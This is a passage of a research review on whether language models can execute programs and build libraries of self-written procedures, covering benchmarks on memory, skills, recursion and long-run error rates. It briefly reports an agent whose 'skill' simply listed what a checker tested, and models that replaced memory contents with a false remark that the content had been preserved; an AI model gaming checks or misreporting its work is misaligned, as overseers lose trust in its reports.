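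Gradient descent may end up far from that minimum, because it changes the weights a little at a time and can settle on narrow rules that already predict the data well. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so if the paper's equation holds, no training procedure can be guaranteed to find the smallest network for every task.

For an interpreter to do better than narrow rules in practice, training has to include many programs that the model hasn't seen before. Present training largely meets this condition, since public code contains an enormous variety of programs. But most of that code appears without a record of its execution, so a model can often predict the next line from how programmers usually write, without working out what the variables contain. New programs also tend to use old operations. A good rule for + is enough for a million programs that use the sign in the usual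 way, but an interpreter would do better when the prompt gave the sign a new meaning.

Capacity is the condition that present training meets least clearly. Storing separate rules is a disadvantage only when the model lacks room for all the rules its training data require. No model can store the behaviour of every possible program, but it only has to handle the programs it is trained on, and many of those are alike. A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for both an interpreter the size of Loom and a great many narrow rules. Weight decay adds some pressure towards more compact solutions, but nobody has shown that it is enough to produce an interpreter in a large language model.

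A rule that is right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps without an error. Standard next-token training doesn't penalise this accumulation of errors. As Malach explains, the model is given the correct text up to each point and only has to predict the next token, so the faulty rule still scores 99% at step 500. Reinforcement learning can be much stricter, because the model continues from its own output and the reward may depend entirely on whether the final answer is right. Developers now use it to train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, so part of current training does reward accuracy over long runs.

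Whether training would put an interpreter in the weights depends largely on whether the model can use an outside one during training. Tzamos describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes code, an outside interpreter executes it, and the result goes back into the model's text. Reinforcement learning with such a tool rewards the model for writing the right program, while the tool does the exact execution. Without the tool, training would put more pressure on the model to execute instructions accurately itself. But that pressure would mainly apply to operations that occur in the training problems, so the model could learn to run familiar code reliably and still fail when a prompt defines a new instruction.

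## Whether a frozen model can write its own programs into memory

A frozen model might gain abilities by saving programs as text and following them later. In the universality proofs, people or an automated search wrote the prompts before the loop started. For structure to develop in memory, the model has to write the programs itself, find them when they would help, and fix them when they fail.

### Natural-language computers

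In 2023, it became popular to compare a model in a loop to a natural-language computer. In this comparison, the model is the processor, the context window is the working memory, and external storage is the disk. Prompts are the programs, and the loop code determines the order in which they run.

Instructions and data take the same form, as they do in a stored-program computer. The instruction "summarise these documents" and the documents are both text, so a model that can write a document can also write an instruction, which the loop code can save for later.

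The comparison is weaker for the processor. A processor gives the same exact result every time it adds the same two numbers. "Summarise this page" has many acceptable results, and a model may produce a different one on each call, so a program made of fifty such steps has no exact specification to check it against. A model call also often takes a second or more, and a processor carries out billions of instructions in that time. But one call can translate a paragraph, which no single processor instruction can do.

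A model's background knowledge can also interfere with the data. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer gives the example of a weather tool that returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto. The model passes on 100°F instead, because that is more plausible. Meijer's remedy comes from processor design, where instructions name the registers that hold the numbers. The loop code keeps the real values, and the model handles only names such as `@weatherPaloAlto`.

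Meijer also proposes turning a model's sequences of tool calls into new tools. A weather tool, for instance, could look up a city's coordinates, use them to find the forecast's address, and download the forecast. Later programs could call this tool by name without repeating those steps.

### Notes that a model writes for itself

Voyager, a 2023 agent for Minecraft, was an early attempt to build up such tools automatically. It used GPT-4 to write short programs for tasks, stored the ones that worked in a skill library, and retrieved them for later tasks, where new programs could call them.

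Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tried a similar idea on puzzles and exam questions. Their memory M is a text that may contain advice, worked solutions or code. For each question xᵢ, the basic version makes two calls:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ), Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ).

In the Gen call, the model answers the question with the memory in its prompt. In the Cur call, the same model judges its answer ỹᵢ without being told whether it was right, and rewrites the memory by adding, correcting or deleting entries. Another version updates the memory before answering and also looks up the three most similar earlier questions.

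The best result was on Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the second version of the memory. Early in the run, it wrote a Python program that tries the possible combinations, saved it, and reused it. The stored program accounts for most of the gain, because GPT-4o solved only 19% with the same instructions and an empty memory. It solved 6% when similar earlier puzzles and its answers to them were pasted into the prompt. An ordinary Python interpreter executed the program, so GPT-4o only had to write it, recognise when to use it and fill in the numbers.

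Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 12% to only 14% with the same setup, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. A model with a memory won't necessarily store a general method in it.

Memory accounts for only part of some of the other gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 23% to 50% on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. It already reached 37% with the fuller instructions and an empty memory, so the memory added four correct answers. GPT-4o did worse on engineering questions with either version of the memory than without one.

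Rewriting the whole memory after every question is also risky. Suzgun and colleagues saw models replace the earlier content with a remark that it had been preserved. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse case, from running the same method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates everyday apps through code. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% with no memory.

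Their own system, ACE, keeps the notes as separate items, including strategies, warnings and snippets of code. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the model. The model proposes new items and corrections, and ordinary code merges them, so a single model call can't erase the other items. With ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. The agent wrote its notes while working on training tasks, and the scores come from separate test tasks, so the notes helped with new problems in the same apps.

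ACE still raised the score to 57.2% without access to correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run successfully. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model updated its notes without correct answers.

### What repeated rewriting does

Repeatedly updating a memory can make it worse, even when the model is given correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the right solution at every update. They used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model had solved all 19 without a memory. After ten rounds of updating its notes one puzzle at a time, it solved only 10. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.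 The solutions were the same both times, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

Some decline was likely because the puzzles chosen were ones the model had already solved, and a few of those successes may have been luck. A larger experiment with 33 puzzles allows a fairer comparison between early and late notes. Average accuracy was 55.1% after the model's first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth.

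Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three ways in which the notes go wrong. The model lumps together puzzles that only look alike, it leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies, and after a run of similar puzzles it writes lessons that fit only those. Newer models with full control over their notes improved at first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
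|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting score, so self-written notes can remain useful, but all four models ended below their best scores.

Keeping the original records is safer than condensing them. Agents that were free to keep, delete or condense each record mostly kept the originals, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. Turning off condensing worked equally well. However, the records grow with every task and eventually no longer fit in the context window. Code is easier to preserve, because the loop code can copy a saved Python function repeatedly without changing a character. The function is at risk only when the model edits it.

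### Calling, failing and revising

A stored program that never changes also keeps its bugs. Suppose that the memory for Game of 24 contains a function called `solve24`, which tries every possible expression and returns one whose value is exactly 24. The next puzzle has the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8. The model calls the function, which returns "no solution", although there is one:

8 / (3 − 8/3) = 8 / (1/3) = 24.

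The function did try this expression, but Python rounds 8/3, so the final value is 23.99999999999999 and the function rejects it. If the instructions say that every puzzle has a solution, the model can tell that `solve24` has failed. It can then look for the cause, change the function to accept any value within a millionth of 24, and run it again. This time the function returns the right expression, and the loop code saves the new version over the old one.

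The model could also wrongly conclude that some puzzles have no solution and save that in a note. The bug would then stay in the function, and the model could use the note to explain the next failure the bug caused.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills, which are folders of instructions that may also contain scripts. For a task that involved calculating a mass from a 3D scan, an agent wrote a skill that assumed the scan was in millimetres, with a conversion factor of 1,000 built into the script. In two trials, the agent doing the task ran the script without checking the assumption and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, though every other step was correct. The trials ended there, so the agent had no chance to learn of the error and fix the script. Ten days later, a change to the benchmark's checker made it accept the millimetre reading as well,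 so even the people who ran the test had not settled which answer was right.

### Libraries of skills

Agents can make good use of procedures that someone else has written. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, and skills curated by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, they also tested skills that the agents had written for themselves:

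| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, and bad instructions were only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills. In a Claude Code run, writing the skill took effort away from the task. The skill in the clearest success was hardly a reusable procedure, because the agent had listed the exact items the checker tested for.

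The test was also hard because the agents had to write each skill without first solving the task. They could not practise, save what worked and correct it later. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), the average loss from self-written skills was only 1.3 percentage points, so the size of the harm depends on the tasks and the setup.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two mathematics systems that build libraries through practice, both with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, small proved results that later proofs can use, and TroVE saves Python functions. Both systems hardly ever reused what they had saved. Follow-up experiments suggested that the gains came mainly from the model correcting its own mistakes and comparing several attempts at the same problem.

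*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) counts a lemma as reused only if it appears in at least two proofs. Its analysis suggests that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. A system's library can therefore grow and its score can rise even if the library contributes little to the improvement.

### Models that call themselves

A model can also write a program for one job and never use it again. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a Python variable instead of placing it in the context window. At first the model receives only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. The code can call a language model on each piece and store the answers in new variables.

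This works best when the answer depends on almost every part of the text. One test requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, and 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs. GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58.0 when its code could call the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76.0 when those calls could lead to further calls, up to three levels deep. With Python but no calls to a model, it scored 43.9, so much of the improvement came from ordinary code. On questions that needed only a few documents out of 1,000, a coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94%, slightly higher than every recursive version.

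Yang and colleagues instead have the model write each call as text between special tokens. The number of calls then depends on how much the model can write, whereas three lines of Python can launch thousands. In both methods, the called model doesn't see the caller's context, so any procedure that several calls need must be in shared storage or in the text of each call.

More levels can also spread mistakes. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and its score on another long-text test fell from 48.0 to 26.0 when Zhang, Kraska and Khattab allowed two levels of calls instead of one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also found that a second level reduced accuracy. In one comparison, the running time grew from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

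A model that writes its own programs may divide up the work badly even when it can carry out a good plan. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of the mathematics questions directly but only 5.6% when it wrote its own recursive programs. That rose to 32.0% when the researchers added hints about how to break the problems down.

In Recursive Language Models, a frozen model writes programs that call other models. But the frozen model writes new programs for every prompt, so no library builds up. The loop code could save the programs that worked, but they would have the same problems of reuse and repair as the skill libraries.

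### Telling procedures from facts

Suppose the memory for Game of 24 also contains `count_solvable`, a function that counts how many puzzles in a list have a solution by calling `solve24` on each one. While `solve24` has its rounding bug, the count is too low for any list that includes 3, 3, 8, 8. Once the model fixes `solve24`, the count is right without any change to `count_solvable`. If the memory had instead held the sentence "3, 3, 8, 8 has no solution", that sentence would still be wrong after the fix.

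A researcher could test whether a memory holds procedures that call one another, or only separate facts, by changing one entry and checking whether the results of every procedure that depends on it change to match. Deleting the entry should make those procedures fail without affecting the others. The procedures should also work together on tasks the agent had not seen when it wrote them. Running the agent with an empty memory and the same number of attempts at each problem would show how much of any improvement comes from the stored text.

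By this standard, GPT-4o's memory for Game of 24 contained one very useful procedure, which Python ran for the model. ACE's notes helped across many tasks, but higher scores alone don't show whether the notes built on one another. LEGO-Prover's reuse counts, which are more direct evidence, were low. A growing library of procedures remains possible, and Voyager's design allowed for one, but the gains in these experiments don't establish that one formed.

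Stored Python functions also rely on an outside interpreter to run them. If the procedures are in English, the model has to carry them out itself, and each procedure that calls another adds steps where the model can make a mistake.

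## How well models execute unfamiliar instructions over many steps

A procedure that a model has saved in English is useful only if the model can carry it out. To do that, the model has to follow instructions unlike those in its training data and keep following them without a mistake for as long as the procedure runs. Tests often mix these two abilities together, although a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Except where noted, the models in the tests in this section had no code tool and had to work out every step in text.

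### Rule tables made up for the test

Llama-4 applied all 1,857 rules of the universal Lag system, but with a prompt that an automated search had tuned to that one system. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 randomly generated rule sets. Each rule set defines a tag system, a close relative of the Lag system. At every step, a tag system looks up the rule for the first symbol of a string, appends the rule's text, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front.

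In one of their examples, the rules are A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D, and each step deletes two symbols. The string BAEEC starts with B, so the system appends D and deletes BA. The run begins

BAEEC → EECD → CDD → DEEEDD

and stops after 18 steps, when only one symbol is left. The benchmark, called TMBench, gives the model the rules and the starting string and asks for the string after each step, up to a limit of 30. With five symbols and up to five symbols in each rule's output, there are about 9 × 10^17 possible rule sets, so a model can't have memorised the runs.

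| Model | Systems run without an error | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92.0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 48.1% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 87.3% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date. They still show that a model could follow rules it had never seen. A lookup table with fixed entries would have failed on nearly every new system, but Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used the rules in its prompt.

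Skill at mathematics didn't reliably predict these scores. o3-mini did better than most of the other models on the AIME mathematics competition but ran only 7 of the 100 systems correctly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The test's limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the models that reason at length. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between TMBench and three established reasoning tests among 12 leading models, but they left out o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, two of the models that fit the pattern worst.

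Wu and colleagues also replaced the letters with digits, Greek letters or punctuation marks. Most models' scores varied with the symbols, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed high. They take this as a sign that Gemini relies on reasoning rather than superficial statistics. The result shows that Gemini's success didn't depend on particular symbols, but since the operation stayed the same, it doesn't show whether Gemini could handle a different kind of rule.

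Changing how many symbols each step deletes was more revealing. Gemini's accuracy was stable when each step deleted 2 to 9 symbols, fell steadily from 10 upwards, and was close to zero above 15. An instruction to delete 16 symbols is no more complicated than one to delete two, and an exact interpreter would follow either. The weak point is probably counting along a string, which the model does less reliably as the count grows.

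### Familiar code with new meanings

Tag systems look nothing like ordinary code, so few patterns learned in training interfere when a model runs one. Another way to test whether a model follows instructions is to give it rules that contradict its training.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a benchmark that gives models a formal definition of a small programming language, specifying exactly what each step of execution does. For `x = y + 2`, with y equal to 3, the rules first replace y with its value, giving `x = 3 + 2`, then replace the sum with 5, and finally store 5 as the value of x. A programmer who had never seen the language could run any program in it by applying the rules in order. The paper concludes that models tend to fall back on what they expect code to mean instead of following the rules.

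*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses a similar approach. Its programs are in C\*, a small language that resembles C. The model has to predict each program's exit code, the number the program returns when it ends. The prompt includes the rules of the language in one of two formal notations. One breaks execution into very small steps, and the other into somewhat larger ones. The rules also cover errors. For example, a program stops at once if it tries to use a variable with no value.

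The experiment includes two kinds of altered language, one that swaps the meanings of familiar keywords and one that replaces those keywords with unfamiliar ones. If + means subtraction under the new rules, a model that follows them evaluates `7 + 5` as 2, while a model that relies on habit answers 12. If the rules instead use an invented symbol for subtraction, the model has no habit to rely on, so it has to consult the rules or guess. Comparing results on the two kinds of language helps to distinguish a model that can't apply new rules from one that can but whose old habits interfere.

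A model that predicts only the final result can reach the right exit code by a shortcut, or the wrong one because of a single mistake in a long and otherwise correct run. TMBench avoids this problem by checking the whole string at every step.

### Writing programs in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and early 2026 on five programming languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a tape. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. All five languages are Turing-complete, so each can solve any problem that Python can.

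The models had to write programs for 80 problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counted only if it gave exactly the right output on all six test inputs. The prompt contained the language's documentation. In the setting that produced most of the best scores, the model could also see what happened when an outside interpreter ran its program, and revise it up to five times. The table gives each language's best score from any model and method, and the number of GitHub projects tagged with that language.

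| Language | Best score | Projects on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | 0% | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 86 |
| Unlambda | 1.2% | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 11 |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score in an unfamiliar language, solving nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. With the documentation alone or with three worked examples, no model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels. The examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. By contrast, Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier test in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language derived from Python, where a model can reuse what it knows.

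Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity. The comparison with Python shows that the problems weren't too hard, but it doesn't separate the effect of a language's rarity from that of its difficulty, because these languages are also awkward by design. Among the five languages, scores don't follow the number of projects. Models scored highest in Befunge-98, which is rarer than Whitespace, and they did better in Shakespeare, the rarest, than in Whitespace or Unlambda.

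This test also requires models to write programs, which involves finding a way to express an algorithm, while an interpreter only has to carry out a program that already exists. A laptop can run Brainfuck programs perfectly without being able to write one, so a model with an excellent interpreter could still score zero on this test. The low scores are more relevant to whether a frozen model could write its own programs into memory. They suggest that it would have trouble doing so in a language very different from those in its training data, even with the manual in the prompt.

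### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that it never corrects one. The chance of completing T steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself T times, or

P(no errors in T steps) = p^T.

At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen probability of success s:

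H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5.

| Errors per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |
| 6.6 in 10 million | 1,048,575 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that a model predicts each token from the text so far). Sinha and colleagues emphasise that small gains in accuracy can make the possible run much longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as long, though the gain looks minor on an ordinary test.

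Gemini's 94% pass rate on 30-step tag systems implies about one error per 500 steps, if the error rate was constant. At that rate, half of its longer runs should fail by about step 340. Wu and colleagues let Gemini continue on ten of the systems until it made a mistake. The earliest mistake came at step 16 and the latest at step 683. They conclude that failure is inevitable because the model is autoregressive and therefore statistical. But any machine with a fixed chance of error at each step will eventually fail unless something corrects its errors, whether or not it is autoregressive.

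A majority vote among three calls is one way to correct them. If the error rate is e, the majority is wrong when exactly two calls are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 74%. (The formula counts two wrong answers as a wrong majority even if they differ from each other, so it slightly overstates the risk.)

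That improvement depends on the three calls making independent mistakes. Suppose the overall error rate is still 1%, but the model always gets one prompt in 1,000 wrong and its mistakes on the other prompts are random. Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes but not the mistakes on these trap prompts, so the error rate falls only to about 0.12%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 29%. Even an unlimited number of votes would leave the error rate at 0.1% and the chance of success at 37%. Rewording the prompt or using a different model might avoid the trap.

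### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg when needed. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move in this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail badly at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to zero with more. Close to that point, they wrote less reasoning before answering, although most were well below their token limit.

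In the part of the study most relevant to an interpreter, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Performance didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks as without it. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps exactly, even when they don't have to discover them.

A constant error rate per move can produce a sudden collapse as the puzzle grows, so the collapse alone doesn't show that anything changes inside the model. If the model made errors on 1% of moves, its chance of success would be 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. Supplying the algorithm wouldn't change these figures if the model already knew it and only made mistakes carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to such mistakes because the models follow the correct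 plan for many moves before going wrong.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the mistakes, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve its first mistake came before move 50. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake came.

Critics objected that some answers were too long for the models to write. At five tokens a move, the solution for 14 disks would take more than 80,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The prompt also told the models to include complete lists of moves in their reasoning, which uses up more of the limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that the failures came far too early for the limit to be the cause. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Setting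 the temperature to zero didn't prevent the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with random sampling but failed at temperature zero.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a Lua program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because choosing each move takes very little work.

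The Lua test shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could execute it, because an ordinary interpreter would run the program. Shojaee and colleagues give a related reason for not allowing tools. They compare their own test to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it, because the teacher wants to see their work and not just the answer.

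Some cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, so failing to solve those cases doesn't count against a model. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that the models already did badly with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. That is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about execution because the models had to find the sequence of crossings as well as carry it out.

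Checker Jumping is a better test than the Tower of Hanoi because it appears to be less familiar, so models had more to gain from being given the algorithm. The player has to swap red and blue checkers along a line by sliding them into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. Shojaee and colleagues supplied the algorithm for this puzzle because critics suspected that the Hanoi algorithm had made no difference only because the models had already memorised it. Models failed at around 24 moves, and again the algorithm didn't help. This is the study's strongest evidence against a general ability to execute written algorithms in early-2025 models.

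### Errors that breed errors

The formula p^T assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that required almost no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If `chair` was 17 and `apple` was −40, the total would go from 0 to 17 to −23.

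Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But fewer than half of Qwen3-32B's runs were still free of errors by turn 15, and it was the best of the smaller open models in the first experiment. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't make the next sum harder. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

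Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem. Asking it to check its earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes introduced new errors. Removing older turns from the prompt helped. This task needs only the recent turns, but in other tasks a context manager that removed older turns might remove something important.

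Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models' reasoning was also removed from the prompt after each turn, which may have led them to handle each turn independently.

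Writing out steps also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. Among the models that reasoned first, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. These are also 2025 models, so their ranking doesn't apply to current ones.

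A transformer could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, whose product is believed to need more sequential work. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without writing out the steps, but they could handle much longer chains when they did.

Something like self-conditioning may also occur in practical tasks. The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled it. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

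### A million steps in separate calls

If a model's own history makes it less reliable, the loop code can start every step with a clean prompt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

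The model made one move per call. The prompt contained a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. A well-known strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Such a rule requires only the current position and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the resulting position, and the loop code copied that position into the next prompt. In principle, the loop works like those in the universality proofs.

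The loop code also held a vote on every move. It kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With a 1% error rate and k = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote on about one step in a million, which gives the full run a 34% chance of success. Raising k to 4 increases that to about 99%. With an error rate of 0.1%, k = 3 gives 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result much less likely, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

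Voting works only if the task is split up. If a single call made 100 moves at 99% accuracy each, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and most of the votes would disagree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The run used k = 3 and finished without an error after more than three million calls. The researchers had estimated the model's error rate beforehand from a sample of moves, and it hardly changed as they added disks, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had seen models fail at different points in puzzles of different sizes. In the new experiment, the model read about the same amount of text in each call, which suggests that much of the trouble in the older test came from producing the whole solution in one continuous text.

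Correlated errors were still a danger. In a trial, the researchers ran the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. But over the full million, a few moves proved unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. The error rate was also much higher for long answers, at around 10% above about 700 tokens, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The loop code therefore rejected any answer that reached 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled another. Rejecting badly formatted answers, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

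Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped only slightly. Gemma 3 12B did much better with one attempt at each turn that included written reasoning than with a vote among several attempts that used about as many tokens in total. This is compatible with Meyerson and colleagues' result, because voting can't help much when most attempts at a step are wrong, or when they share a prompt that leads them to the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues began with a step the model nearly always got right, and they kept earlier attempts out of the prompt.

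Before the run started, people also chose the strategy, decided what counted as one step, and identified the disk positions and the previous move as all the state the task needed. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of "insight" from execution and claim success only at execution. They report promising early results with a version in which models divide up multiplication problems themselves. They leave open whether every important task can be divided into steps that are easy enough, and whether anyone could find that division with reasonable effort.

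### What success and failure imply about an interpreter

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on random tag systems rule out memorised answers, but they are weaker evidence for a learned interpreter. A model can run any tag system by repeating one routine, in which it finds the rule for the first symbol, copies the rule's output to the end, and deletes from the front. It could have learned that routine and still be unable to follow a loop or a redefined + sign. Tag systems that delete two symbols at a time are universal, but this doesn't show that the model has a broad interpreter, because a loop built around a 30-entry table is also universal. Evidence of a broad interpreter would have to come from one model that handled many kinds of instruction, including operations invented for the test.

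The million-step run adds little evidence about how well models execute unfamiliar instructions, because every call applied the same short strategy to a new position. It does show that a loop can make a model's steps extremely reliable. But a short conventional program could have made the same moves. Similarly, a transformer trained only to add can extend its procedure to longer numbers without being able to run any other program.

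Occasional random errors are only weak evidence that a model lacks an interpreter. Ordinary computers also suffer random errors in memory and communication, and they have machinery to correct them. If a model applied any instruction correctly 99.8% of the time, we could reasonably say it had an interpreter, though an unreliable one, and voting could make it dependable. Such a model could still fail after 683 steps, and its accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi could still collapse as the number of moves doubles.

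Errors are more damaging when they depend on things that shouldn't affect the step. Adding 17 to a total is the same operation whether or not the earlier totals were right, but models that answered without reasoning got it wrong more often when the history contained mistakes. This suggests that whatever carried out the addition was also influenced by that history. The models might still contain an interpreter whose output competes with a tendency to continue the pattern in the text. The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which fits that explanation but would also fit their having learned a separate habit of ignoring old answers.

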